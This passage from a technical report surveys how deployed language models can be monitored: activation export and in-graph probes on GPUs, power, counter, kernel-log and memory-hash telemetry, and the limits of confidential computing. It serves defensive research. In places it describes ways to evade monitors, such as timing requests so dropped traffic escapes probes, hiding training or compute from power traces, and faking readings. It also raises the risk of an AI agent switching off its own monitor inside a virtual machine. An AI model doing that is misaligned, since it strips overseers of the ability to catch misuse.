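In the online tests, vLLM served requests that arrived at random, at average rates of 1 to 256 a second. The overhead of about 6% is an average at moderate load, and DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests a second. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, took 7.3 milliseconds per token instead of 7.0. The alternatives were much slower even at one request a second. With IBM's vLLM Hook plug-in, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without monitoring, and later tokens took five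 to eight times as long. The debugging interface of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, roughly doubled the time per token, from 4.5 to 9.3 milliseconds on Qwen3-4B. Both tools stop to copy activations to the host at every step.

The comparison with vLLM Hook is already out of date. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November version that builds its captures into the CUDA graphs by default. The paper calls the remaining overhead small but gives no figure.

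Some of the test conditions favoured DMI-Lib. The offline tests compared it with a library that is slower than a production engine, so any fixed delay was a smaller share of the total time. The database was also held in main memory. In a separate test, writing to a database on disk made the run 4.9% longer than capturing the data without storing it.

The models had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. As with the compute for probes, the amount of data per operation should fall as models grow. For every billion operations, Llama-3.1-8B produces about 16 KB of residual streams, and a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers produces about 9 KB. Splitting a model across GPUs may cause difficulties that this calculation leaves out, though DMI-Lib's overhead was only 1.7% to 3.3% on Qwen3-14B with up to four GPUs.

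### When the link is the limit

Yu and colleagues also deliberately overloaded the link by running only prefill, which produces activations fastest. A small set of hook points added 13% to 32% to the running time. All 325 hook points, including attention patterns, added 575% to 726%. PyTorch hooks added 807%, so DMI-Lib lost most of its advantage. A larger ring buffer only delayed the slowdown.

Capturing less data greatly reduced the overhead. With fewer hook points, the overhead was between 0.4% and 16.9%, compared with 28% to 300% for PyTorch hooks. When Yu and colleagues instead let the software drop some conversations, the overhead fell from 692% to 56%. A 56% overhead is still a large slowdown for a commercial service, and part of the traffic went unobserved.

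A rough calculation for Llama-3.1-8B shows which captures the link can carry. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that DMI-Lib's full set of hook points, which covers the residual stream, queries, keys, values, MLP inputs and outputs and more, captured about 13 times as much data per token as the output of every layer alone. That figure is for Qwen3-4B, but suppose it also holds for the Llama model:

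| Data leaving one H100 (the link can send 64 GB/s) | Residual stream at all 32 layers | Full set of hook points |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, 64 users with 4,000 tokens of context each | 1.1 GB/s | 15 GB/s |
| Prefill at full speed | 16 GB/s | about 210 GB/s |

The full set of activations during prefill exceeds the link's limit. Full attention patterns for long prompts do too, because their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. Residual streams, and nearly everything during decode, fit within the limit, so the main obstacle to exporting them was software, and better software has removed most of it. Encrypting the link, as confidential computing does, can lower the limit.

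The software's choice of which conversations to drop affects oversight. If a monitor treated unrecorded conversations as harmless, an attacker could evade it by sending requests when the server is busiest, especially under the rule that drops the newest first. An operator could instead prioritize conversations that another monitor has flagged. The operator could also save the text of dropped conversations and recompute their activations later, but by then the user would already have the answer.

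### Running probes inside the model's graph

Activations don't have to leave the GPU if the probe runs there. OrigaMI, the system that Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, compiles probes into the model's CUDA graph and sends only their results to the host, typically a few bytes per request. Blum and colleagues tested nine programs that read or modify activations on four models with 8 to 123 billion weights, using two to eight A100 GPUs. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. Six programs running at once on Llama-3.1-8B reduced throughput by 9.7%.

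The system can also read attention patterns, through a modified version of FlashAttention that reports only weights above a chosen threshold. The weights that a token gives to earlier tokens add up to one, so at most 100 can reach 1%, however long the prompt is. The kernel can also discard most weights early, because the running total only grows as it goes through the blocks, and an earlier token whose share is below the threshold can't rise above it later. A second kernel then removes the tokens whose share fell below the threshold later on. Reading the patterns this way increased the time between tokens by 4.9% on 16,000-token prompts, compared with 22.7% for computing them a second time.

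Sparse autoencoders still add much more overhead. One autoencoder increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model, and five increased it by 14% to 43%. Memory is part of the problem. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, split across four GPUs, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each. When Blum and colleagues switched them off and gave the memory back to the cache, the server could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

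Even a measurement that needs little computation can be slow if it consists of many kernels. The first version of Wei and colleagues' measurement cut the throughput of Qwen2.5-7B by 53% when it ran on every layer, even though it kept the CUDA graphs. Combining several dozen kernels into one reduced the loss to 10%. Measuring only one of the 28 layers reduced throughput by 0.9%, which was within the noise.

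Running probes on the GPU has two disadvantages for oversight. The operator has to choose the probes in advance, whereas exported activations can be used to train new probes after an incident. OrigaMI also doesn't strictly isolate the programs it runs from each other's memory, and Blum and colleagues say a production system would need that isolation. The lack of isolation would matter most if an outside auditor supplied the probe, because the operator would then be running someone else's code next to its customers' data.

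### Stopping an answer in time

A probe can block a harmful answer only if its score arrives early enough. Khatri's library, released in November 2026, offers two modes. An inline probe runs before the model produces the next token and can end the request. If the probe takes too long, the operator can choose whether the answer continues or stops. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue while the model keeps generating, so it can raise an alarm but can't block the answer.

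Inline probes are awkward in vLLM because it processes all users' requests in a batch together. Waiting for one user's probe delays everyone else, and the model still produces at least one more token before the request ends. Khatri recommends against such timed waiting when a server handles several requests at once.

Asynchronous probes avoid the delay but can lose data. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model. When the queue could drop entries, generation kept its normal speed, but the probe received only about half of the activations. Throughput fell by 53% when the queue had to keep every entry.

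These tests ran GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, on a laptop's processor. Most differences in speed were too small to separate from chance. Khatri used a GPU only to check that the library captured the right values, and makes no claim about its overhead there. But the laptop timings for eight small neural-network probes suggest that the design would be too slow for a busy GPU. The probes took 1.28 milliseconds per generated token, or 2.7% of the laptop's time. A GPU serving Llama-3.1-8B to 64 users produces a token for each of them in about 15 milliseconds. If the host ran the same probes for each user in turn at the laptop's speed, they would take 82 milliseconds. The library also needs CUDA graphs switched off in vLLM. Khatri plans to add probes that run on the GPU, which would avoid the copy to the host.

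### Activation export for faster models

Developers also have a commercial reason to make activations accessible. In speculative decoding, the small model that drafts tokens works better when it receives the large model's activations, and training it requires activations in bulk. vLLM added a built-in way to save them for this training. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that vLLM could already pass activations to a draft model. The new feature sets up a dummy draft model that stores the activations it receives in a cache, and existing software for moving caches writes them to disk. For an 8,000-token prompt, the activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB.

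The first version of vLLM's feature saved only the prompt's activations and blocked the engine while it wrote to disk. vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, describes background writing and an option to include the answer's tokens. Operators still have to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that they don't delay other users. DMI-Lib's developers report that it has 15 to 17 times less overhead than vLLM's feature during prefill on Qwen3-4B, while capturing far more data.

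The same need has led engineers to export activations from much larger models. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* describes how engineers trained a draft model for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights. One group of GPUs ran Kimi and sent its activations over a fast network straight into the memory of the GPUs training the draft model. A 128,000-token sample produced about 7 GB of activations from four points in the model. At that rate, the 6 billion tokens of training data would produce about 340 TB, none of which had to be stored on disk. The project shows that engineers can move activations out of a frontier-sized model in bulk, but it provides little evidence about the effect on a live service because the GPUs running Kimi were not serving customers at the same time.

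### Chips other than GPUs

All of these GPU measurements come from Nvidia hardware, and other accelerators would need different methods. Google's TPUs run programs compiled in advance, and the compiler fuses steps in much the same way. To read an activation, a developer generally has to add that step to the program before compiling it. Google uses activation probes on Gemini, which it serves on TPUs, so this is possible for a company that controls the model, the compiler and the chip. Amazon's Trainium chips also run compiled programs, so developers would have to add hook points before compiling there too.

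Chips that rely on on-chip memory have less room for a buffer. Yu and colleagues used a 2 GB ring buffer when they measured DMI-Lib's effect on memory, which is about four times the memory of a Groq 3. On such a chip, the buffer would have to be much smaller, or the probe would have to run where the activations are. The activations would also be spread across more chips. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fills 140 Groq 3 chips, so each chip holds little more than half a layer. A probe that reads one layer would need data from two or three chips, and one that reads every layer would need data from across the system.

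Wafer-scale chips, such as those from Cerebras, put the processor cores and a large amount of memory on one very large piece of silicon. This keeps the activations together, but any data to be analyzed off the chip must still leave through connections far slower than the on-chip memory.

Chips with fixed weights would be the hardest to adapt later for reading activations. Their designers build one model's weights into the circuits to save the time and energy of fetching them. A probe on such a chip would need either an output for the residual stream or some rewritable memory for its own weights next to the right layer. Designers would have to include one of these before manufacture because a software update could not add either, whereas developers can decide to read activations on a GPU years after it was made.

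## What a chip can record about its own work

Designers can also build circuits into a chip to record what it does. Current GPUs already measure their power draw and count operations. Researchers have proposed more detailed records: lists of the kernels that ran, fingerprints of memory, and statistics of the activations. Most of these proposals are meant to detect secret training runs or hardware faults, so the records may reveal little about how a model behaves. The records' value to an auditor also depends on who could falsify them. A cloud customer usually can't change the provider's readings, but a company that runs its own chips controls the software that collects its readings.

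### Power draw

Training and inference leave different traces in a GPU's power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. Their classifier needed five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training is the optimiser update, when the GPU changes the model's weights at the end of a training step. Memory bandwidth limits this operation, so power draw briefly drops.

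An operator can try to hide this sign. The most effective of four tested methods trained only a small set of added weights and mixed the training steps with decoy inference. A classifier trained on only the other three methods detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that checks for the power drop raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The four methods slowed training by 28% to 69%.

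In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the work that an operator had declared and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. But this method relies on a reference recording that contains only declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all of one hidden run, in which training and inference shared the GPU. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it only on ordinary training would not have exposed the problem.

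Power is a much weaker guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, model a chip's power as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ covers everything else. A meter outside the chip measures only P, while the operator can change r through the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. If an honest run of a declared job could use from 60 to 100 units of energy, an operator could do the job with 60 and use the other 40 for hidden work.

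Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100 GPUs to calculate an upper bound on the work that could be hidden from a power trace. In the worst case, the bound was 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared number format over the same period, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions. Even that is thousands of times the share of computation that a linear probe needs, so a power meter could not show whether a probe had run.

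### Performance counters

Nvidia's management library provides basic readings such as temperature, clock speeds, memory use and PCIe traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine of these readings once a second without measurably slowing the workload. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds the classifier had not been trained on.

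*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists more detailed counters on the H100, which track operations, instructions, memory accesses, and NVLink and PCIe traffic. Nvidia built them for debugging and disables them in confidential mode, which shields a workload from the machine's operator. Reading counters for every kernel can also slow a job down. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, which does this with a debugging tool, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

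Counters can show how busy a chip was and how much data it exchanged with others, but not what the model wrote. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, a harmful answer takes the same number of operations as a harmless one of the same length. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from which weights a model used. A record that detailed would be useful to an auditor but would also expose private conversations.

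Counters are also a poor way to check that monitoring took place. Linear probes add so few operations that normal variation in traffic would hide them. A second model used as a monitor would add far more, but extra customers could cause the same increase.

An operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay those from an approved job. Better classifiers can't solve this, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware protects the readings from tampering. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small metering blocks spread across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. On-chip metering has no working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

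### Lists of kernels

A kernel log would record which programs ran on the chip and in what order. If a probe has its own kernels in the model's CUDA graph, the log could show that the probe ran. It would also have exposed the failure described earlier, in which the recorded graphs left out a measurement without anyone noticing.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the size of such a log by assuming that each accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe. For 100,000 accelerators working on one job, the complete log would grow by 1 GB a second. They conclude that in much larger clusters, individual devices could not each keep a full copy.

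For a chip that serves a language model, 10 kernels a second is far too low. It would mean that each kernel ran for a tenth of a second, but Llama-3.1-8B took only about 7 milliseconds for a whole decode step in the DMI-Lib tests. Assume that other chips take as long, and that each step runs about 300 kernels, or nine to ten in each of the model's 32 layers. The kernel count is a guess, not a measurement. The chip would then run about 43,000 kernels a second:

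| What the log records | One chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kernels a second, 1 KB each (Petrie and Aarne's estimate) | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Every kernel in decode, 1 KB each | 43 MB/s | 4.3 TB/s |
| Each graph replay, 1 KB each | 143 KB/s | 14 GB/s |
| Each graph replay, 64 bytes each | 9 KB/s | 0.9 GB/s |

Logging every kernel would produce 3.7 TB per chip per day. With 64 users, that would be about 1,200 times the size of the answers' text. But a CUDA graph runs the same kernels at every replay, so the log could store the full list once, then add a short entry for each replay with the graph's fingerprint and the time. With 64-byte entries, the log would be slightly smaller than Petrie and Aarne estimated. Kernels that run outside a graph would still need their own entries.

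If the host's software writes the log, an operator can leave kernels out or mislabel one program as another. Petrie and Aarne propose that FlexHEG's separate processor observe the instructions and recompute random parts of the results. Even an accurate log would not show whether a prompt is harmful or whether a probe's weights are useless, because the same kernels run in either case.

### Hashed snapshots of memory

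To establish which weights a chip used, an auditor needs a record of its memory. FlexHEG takes its method from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to verify rules on large training runs. The method uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the data changes. It works like this:

1. At random times, the chip's firmware briefly freezes its work. If the times were predictable, a developer could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.
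2. The firmware computes a hash of the weights in memory and sends a copy of the weights to the developer's own storage.
3. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a trusted server.
4. Later, an inspector picks chips at random and reads their hashes. The developer must produce the weights that match, and cannot substitute others because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.
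5. The developer also provides a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. The two sides then check that this run would have produced the weights in the snapshot.

In Petrie and Aarne's version, the snapshots cover the chip's memory more generally, and the developer provides the code and input data that account for the changes between snapshots. They warn that checking this by hand could take skilled engineers a lot of time.

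The snapshots can be infrequent. In one of Shavit's examples, a developer owns 100,000 H100s, each of which takes a snapshot about once every ten days. Suppose the developer breaks a limit of 10²⁵ operations by doing another 10²⁵ over 30 days. This takes about 3,800 chips at full speed, or 3.8% of the total. About 95% of them (1 − e⁻³) will take at least one snapshot in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and an inspector who checks 63 chips has a 90% chance of finding some. Checking 63 chips every 30 days comes to about 770 inspections a year.

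Snapshots could still slow a large training run. Sending all 80 GB of an H100's memory over PCIe takes about 1.25 seconds. If 100,000 chips work in step, some chip takes a snapshot every 8.6 seconds on average. If the others must wait each time, the run loses more than a tenth of its time. Copying only the weights would reduce the delay, because training also fills the memory with other data.

Shavit designed the scheme for training but notes that it could also cover inference. A model's weights don't change while it serves users, so a matching hash would show that the chip held the model that auditors had tested. A snapshot could also show that a probe's real weights were in memory, though not that the chip used them. A snapshot of the whole memory would include the cached keys and values of users' conversations, which might help an investigation but would raise privacy problems.

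A developer could try to cheat by directing the firmware to the wrong part of memory, since different programs store weights in different places. Shavit suggests also logging the compiled code, so that inspectors can work out where the weights were. The chip must refuse older firmware that lacks the logging function. Someone with unlimited physical access could probably defeat these protections, so inspectors would have to check the chips for signs of tampering. Some chips would have to be exempt, because Shavit found no reliable way to tell training from other kinds of computing. Ansari concludes in a review that the scheme still needs research and development.

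### Statistics of activations

The most detailed of these records would come from counters that measure activations as the chip computes them. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues designed such counters in *BARE-AI* (2026) to detect bit-flip attacks, in which an attacker changes individual bits of a model's weights in memory. In one earlier experiment, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

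The counters measure properties of each layer such as sparsity (the share of activations near zero), entropy (how spread out their values are) and drift from a stored profile of the undamaged model. A small classifier on the chip uses these measurements to check whether someone has altered the weights. If it detects tampering, it identifies the layers that changed most, and the system resets extreme weights in those layers to their layer's average.

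Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% on vision models and 74% to 95% on language models. The language models were small, and repairing them had little success:

| Model | Bits flipped | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After repair | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91% | 1.25% | 9% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22% | 27% | 82% |
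| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 67.8% | 15% | 28% | 84% |

The highest figures for language models, 90% for Llama and 95% for Qwen, came from a different test, which used versions with 8-bit weights. Detection was 95% to 98% accurate when the attacker flipped bits in a number's exponent, which change its size greatly, but only 70% to 75% accurate for bits in the mantissa, which change it slightly. For mantissa bits, the false alarm rate was 10% to 15%.

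These detection results come from software that imitated the counters on an ordinary GPU. To estimate the hardware overhead, Rahaman and colleagues used design software to turn the circuit into a layout of logic gates for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, then compared it with scaled estimates for Eyeriss, an older research chip for vision networks. The monitor added less than 4% to the area, less than 3% to the energy and about 10% to the time per inference. With only 20 counters, the added time fell to about 6%.

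The area and delay figures cover only four vision networks, so they may not hold for language models. For Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, Rahaman and colleagues report only an energy overhead, of about 3%. Nobody has yet built the chip, and the synthesised circuit contains a much smaller classifier than the one in the detection tests. The smaller classifier's accuracy is unknown.

### Could these counters run probes?

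BARE-AI detects damaged weights, not deception or misuse. A model with intact weights can still help with a cyberattack, and its activation statistics may look normal while it does so. Most of these statistics also discard the information a probe needs. For example, the vectors (3, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1, 0) have the same average, sparsity and entropy, but a probe that reads only the first number would return 3 for the first vector and 0 for the second.

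The drift measurement is an exception. It uses the cosine similarity between the current activations and a stored profile, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A linear probe also computes a dot product with the activations, but it uses a learned vector. A circuit that can compare full activation vectors could therefore run a linear probe if someone loaded the probe's vector in place of the profile.

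Probes would need more memory than BARE-AI provides. Rahaman and colleagues describe storing a few numbers per layer, a few kilobytes in total, while a probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs 8 KB and probes on all 32 layers need 262 KB. The counters would also have to keep each token separate. BARE-AI averages over a batch, which on a busy server would mix many users' conversations.

A counter built into the arithmetic units could measure values that a fused kernel never writes to HBM, which would avoid some of the software problems with reading activations. But a GPU's circuits compute small blocks of large matrices, and only the software tracks which layer, token and user each block belongs to. The operator's software would have to supply this information, which could be wrong.

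BARE-AI keeps its raw measurements on the chip and sends out only a verdict and sometimes the number of the affected layer. This protects users' privacy and needs almost no bandwidth. But, as with stored probe scores, an investigator could not use the verdicts to train a new probe. The design protects a chip's owner from outside attackers, whereas an auditor may need protection from the owner. Whoever could sign the firmware would decide which probes ran.

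Speed is not a strong reason to build probes into hardware, because OrigaMI already runs them on existing GPUs with an average loss of about 2%, compared with BARE-AI's estimated 10% delay on a very different chip. A better reason would be to produce evidence that the operator can't fake, which would require protected firmware and a trustworthy way to label the activations.

In *3D Guard-Layer*, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) propose a larger monitor for chips in devices such as cars and drones, built as a second layer of silicon stacked on the main chip. This layer would analyse readings from the main chip's sensors and hold backup AI models that could take over during an attack. They estimate that it would add from 3.75% to nearly 60% to the manufacturing cost, with the highest percentages for the cheapest chips. They provide outline code for five monitoring agents, but they built no chip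 or prototype and did not test whether the system could detect attacks.

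## Confidential computing and its limits on monitoring

Confidential computing is a hardware mode that encrypts and isolates a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read its memory. A hospital that sends patient records to a model in the cloud, or a developer that runs secret weights on rented GPUs, may want protection during the computation too.

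Nvidia first offered confidential computing on the H100, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists support on the two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Confidential computing is good for privacy and security, but the protections that keep out a thief also keep out a cloud provider or inspector who wants to oversee a model.

### How Nvidia's confidential mode works

The GPU needs a host processor with a matching feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe it, the two chips work together like this:

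1. The host processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own encrypted memory. The hypervisor, which manages virtual machines on the host, can stop this one but cannot read its memory.
2. The GPU loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A firewall then blocks outside access to the part of GPU memory that holds the customer's code and data.
3. The GPU and its driver inside the virtual machine agree on secret keys and encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer, a shared area of host memory that holds only encrypted data.
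4. The GPU signs an attestation report, a statement of its identity, firmware and security settings. A verifier compares the report with a list of approved values from Nvidia.
5. If the report passes, the customer's programs can run on the GPU.

The GPU does not encrypt its HBM, so arithmetic and memory reads run at normal speed. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the GPU relies on the firewall instead, because an attacker would have to open the chip package to reach the memory directly.

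A customer can assign up to eight GPUs to one virtual machine. Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, send data to each other over NVLink unencrypted, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it.

### What the mode blocks

Gu and colleagues checked the firewall by scanning the control registers of two H100s from the host. The scan returned non-zero data from 7.94% of positions with confidential mode off and 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. Nvidia has not published what they all contain. The management controller that technicians use to service a server remotely can normally reach almost everything in it. In confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the controller gets only basic information on the card's health.

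The host can still see the size and timing of some messages to the GPU, and Gu and colleagues could infer certain management commands from unencrypted headers. A probe on the power cable would also still measure current. These signals reveal little about the text a model is generating.

The GPU also disables its performance counters, because an intruder could use them to infer what a workload is doing. Developers need the counters to make their programs faster, so Nvidia provides a second mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. An operator can't use this mode secretly, because a GPU running in it identifies itself and fails attestation, according to the August 2025 release notes for the Blackwell B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). An auditor therefore can't get the counters from a GPU that passes attestation.

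Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about whether confidential computing allows profilers, the tools that record what a GPU program does and how long it takes. An operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) lists developer tools such as Nsight Systems as blocked in confidential mode. The current NVIDIA *Release Notes* for Nsight Systems describe a crash that can occur when tracing a program in CC-DevTools, the developer mode, which implies that tracing normally works there. But the current NVIDIA *Release Notes* for Nsight Compute, which measures individual kernels, rule out profiling in "any Confidential Computing mode". An auditor who planned to rely on the developer mode would have to test it on the exact hardware and software involved.

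The last restriction affects GPUDirect RDMA, which lets another company's device, such as a network card, read GPU memory without going through the host. Both 2025 documents list it as unsupported. This rules out both a separate monitoring device that reads activations straight from the GPU and a direct transfer to GPUs on other servers. The activations would first have to pass through the virtual machine, which would decrypt them and encrypt them again for the network.

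### Overseers outside and inside the machine

None of these restrictions stops software inside the virtual machine from reading the model's activations. The model's serving software runs there and can include hooks, probes or a second model, as on any other server.

| Evidence | Cloud provider or inspector outside | Monitor inside |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Encrypted | Readable |
| Activations | Blocked | Readable |
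| Performance counters | Disabled | Disabled, except in developer mode |
| Power draw at the cable | Measurable | Not directly measurable |
| Attestation report | Available if the customer shares it | Available |

How much confidential computing limits monitoring depends on who is overseeing whom. A developer that runs its own model in a confidential virtual machine can monitor it as before, but the cloud provider loses the most visibility. Petrie and Aarne suggested that a provider could act as the trusted intermediary under domestic regulation, but in confidential mode the provider would know little more than who the customer was, how many GPUs they used and for how long. It could still cut off the network or the power.

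A developer can also lose the ability to monitor its own model. Nvidia promotes its confidential-computing mode for models that run in a customer's data centre, where it keeps the customer from copying the weights. The conversations then stay with the customer, so the developer can monitor them only if it ships a monitor with the model.

### Attesting a monitor

Attestation can show an outsider that a monitor was loaded. The evidence has to come from the virtual machine's measurement, a hash of the software it loaded, because the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the programs that run on it.

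Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of this kind for AI agents. A public program contains the monitor, which they call a guardrail, and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The protected machine measures this program before loading the developer's private agent, so the agent stays secret. For each answer, the machine signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user can check from this report that the public program produced that answer.

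The checks caught every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed report and 100 to the answer. Answers took 25% to 38% longer to generate than on an ordinary server, and signing each report took another 0.1 seconds. The test used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a protected environment without a GPU, and the program called its AI models over the internet. When the guardrail was Llama Guard 3, the report therefore proved that the program had called this model but not that the outside service had run it properly.

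On a confidential GPU, the model and the monitor could run inside the same protected machine. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture describe a general platform for attested AI workloads that might serve as a base. The arrangement could work like this:

1. The developer builds a software image with the serving engine, the monitor and the monitor's weights. An overseer reviews it and records its hash.
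2. When the virtual machine starts, the host processor measures the image and the GPU reports its firmware and settings.
3. A key server checks both reports. If they match the approved versions, it releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.
4. The model serves users while the monitor reads its text or activations.
5. The monitor encrypts its alerts and sends them to the overseer.

Attestation is already normally used to withhold a decryption key until a machine passes a check, but this only restrains someone who has no other copy of the weights. If the check required a monitor, a customer who received an encrypted model could not start it without one. The developer could still run its own copy unmonitored on another machine, so an outside party that distrusts the developer would need further proof that this isn't happening.

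### Weak points of the arrangement

A matching hash proves only that the approved code was loaded, so how far the result can be trusted depends on who wrote and reviewed that code. Publishing the monitor lets anyone inspect it, but Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can then practise getting past it. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A secret monitor would be harder to practise against, but users would have to trust the reviewer. Every new model would also need a new probe, review and hash.

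The monitor could also stop working after it loads. Attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A start-up check would not have caught Wei and colleagues' missing measurements. To guard against such failures, the monitor could regularly send the overseer a signed count of the tokens it has scored.

An AI agent that can run commands inside the virtual machine might switch the monitor off. Jin and colleagues raise this risk and suggest that, after the measurement, the developer be allowed to load only prompts that cannot execute code. A coding agent has to execute code, so the operator could run its tools in a separate virtual machine.

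Alerts that go only to the customer are useless when the customer is the one misusing the model, but alerts to an outside overseer have to cross a network that the host controls. The host can't read or forge them, but it can block them, and Nvidia excludes denial of service from the attacks that the mode protects against. The overseer would therefore have to treat silence as a warning. An alert that quotes the conversation can also let private text leave the machine.

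Physical attacks are a more serious problem for oversight than for ordinary cloud security. Confidential computing mode protects against basic attacks, such as a device that records traffic on the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, and Gu and colleagues report that the threat model treats opening the GPU package as highly impractical. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud technician who wants one customer's data, but less so when the suspect is a large company or government that owns thousands of the chips and can accept destroying some. Anyone who extracted a signing key could also produce valid reports for a machine with no monitor.

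Everyone involved also has to trust the chip makers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the strength of attestation in general depends on the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved values and the vendor's infrastructure. Gu and colleagues could inspect only one part of Nvidia's system, the driver's kernel module, because the rest is proprietary. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (2025) says that vendors and cloud providers are developing these protocols with limited input from other security experts.

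### Overhead on Blackwell Ultra

Nvidia measured the overhead of confidential mode on an HGX B300, a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, using 2026 software. The model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. These are some of the results, all for answers of 1,024 tokens:

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput loss, 8,192-token prompts |
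|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Across the 14 combinations Nvidia tested, the performance loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two combinations lost 2% or less.

The tests covered ordinary text generation, and the published setup includes no monitor or activation export. NVIDIA attributes the overhead to slower launches of GPU work, which affect small kernels most, and to encryption, which reduces bandwidth between the GPU and the host. Monitoring can add to both. A monitor that launches many small kernels would therefore probably slow the model more than it would without confidential computing. A probe inside the model's CUDA graph would avoid most of these launches.

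Exporting activations could be much slower. When Nvidia introduced the mode in 2023, the host processor's encryption speed limited transfers to about 4 GB a second, a sixteenth of the H100's normal PCIe speed. For Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, the earlier estimates compare with that limit as follows:

| Data leaving the GPU | Rate | Within 4 GB/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe scores, prefill at full speed | 0.0001 GB/s | Yes |
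| One layer's residual stream, prefill at full speed | 0.5 GB/s | Yes |
| All 32 layers, decode for 64 users | 1.1 GB/s | Yes |
| Full set of hook points, decode for 64 users | 15 GB/s | No |
| All 32 layers, prefill at full speed | 16 GB/s | No |

Encryption should slow newer systems less. Nvidia's operations guide recommends a version of the OpenSSL encryption library that encrypts faster on recent processors. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the link directly, without a bounce buffer, if the host processor and firmware support it.

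Synchronization can be a problem as well as bandwidth. DMI-Lib relies on copying data to the host in the background. Nvidia warns on its benchmark page that confidential mode can make such copies effectively synchronous, so that the program waits for each one to finish. Engineers fixed this for generated tokens by moving the copying to a separate worker. Activation export might need a similar fix, and someone would have to measure the result.

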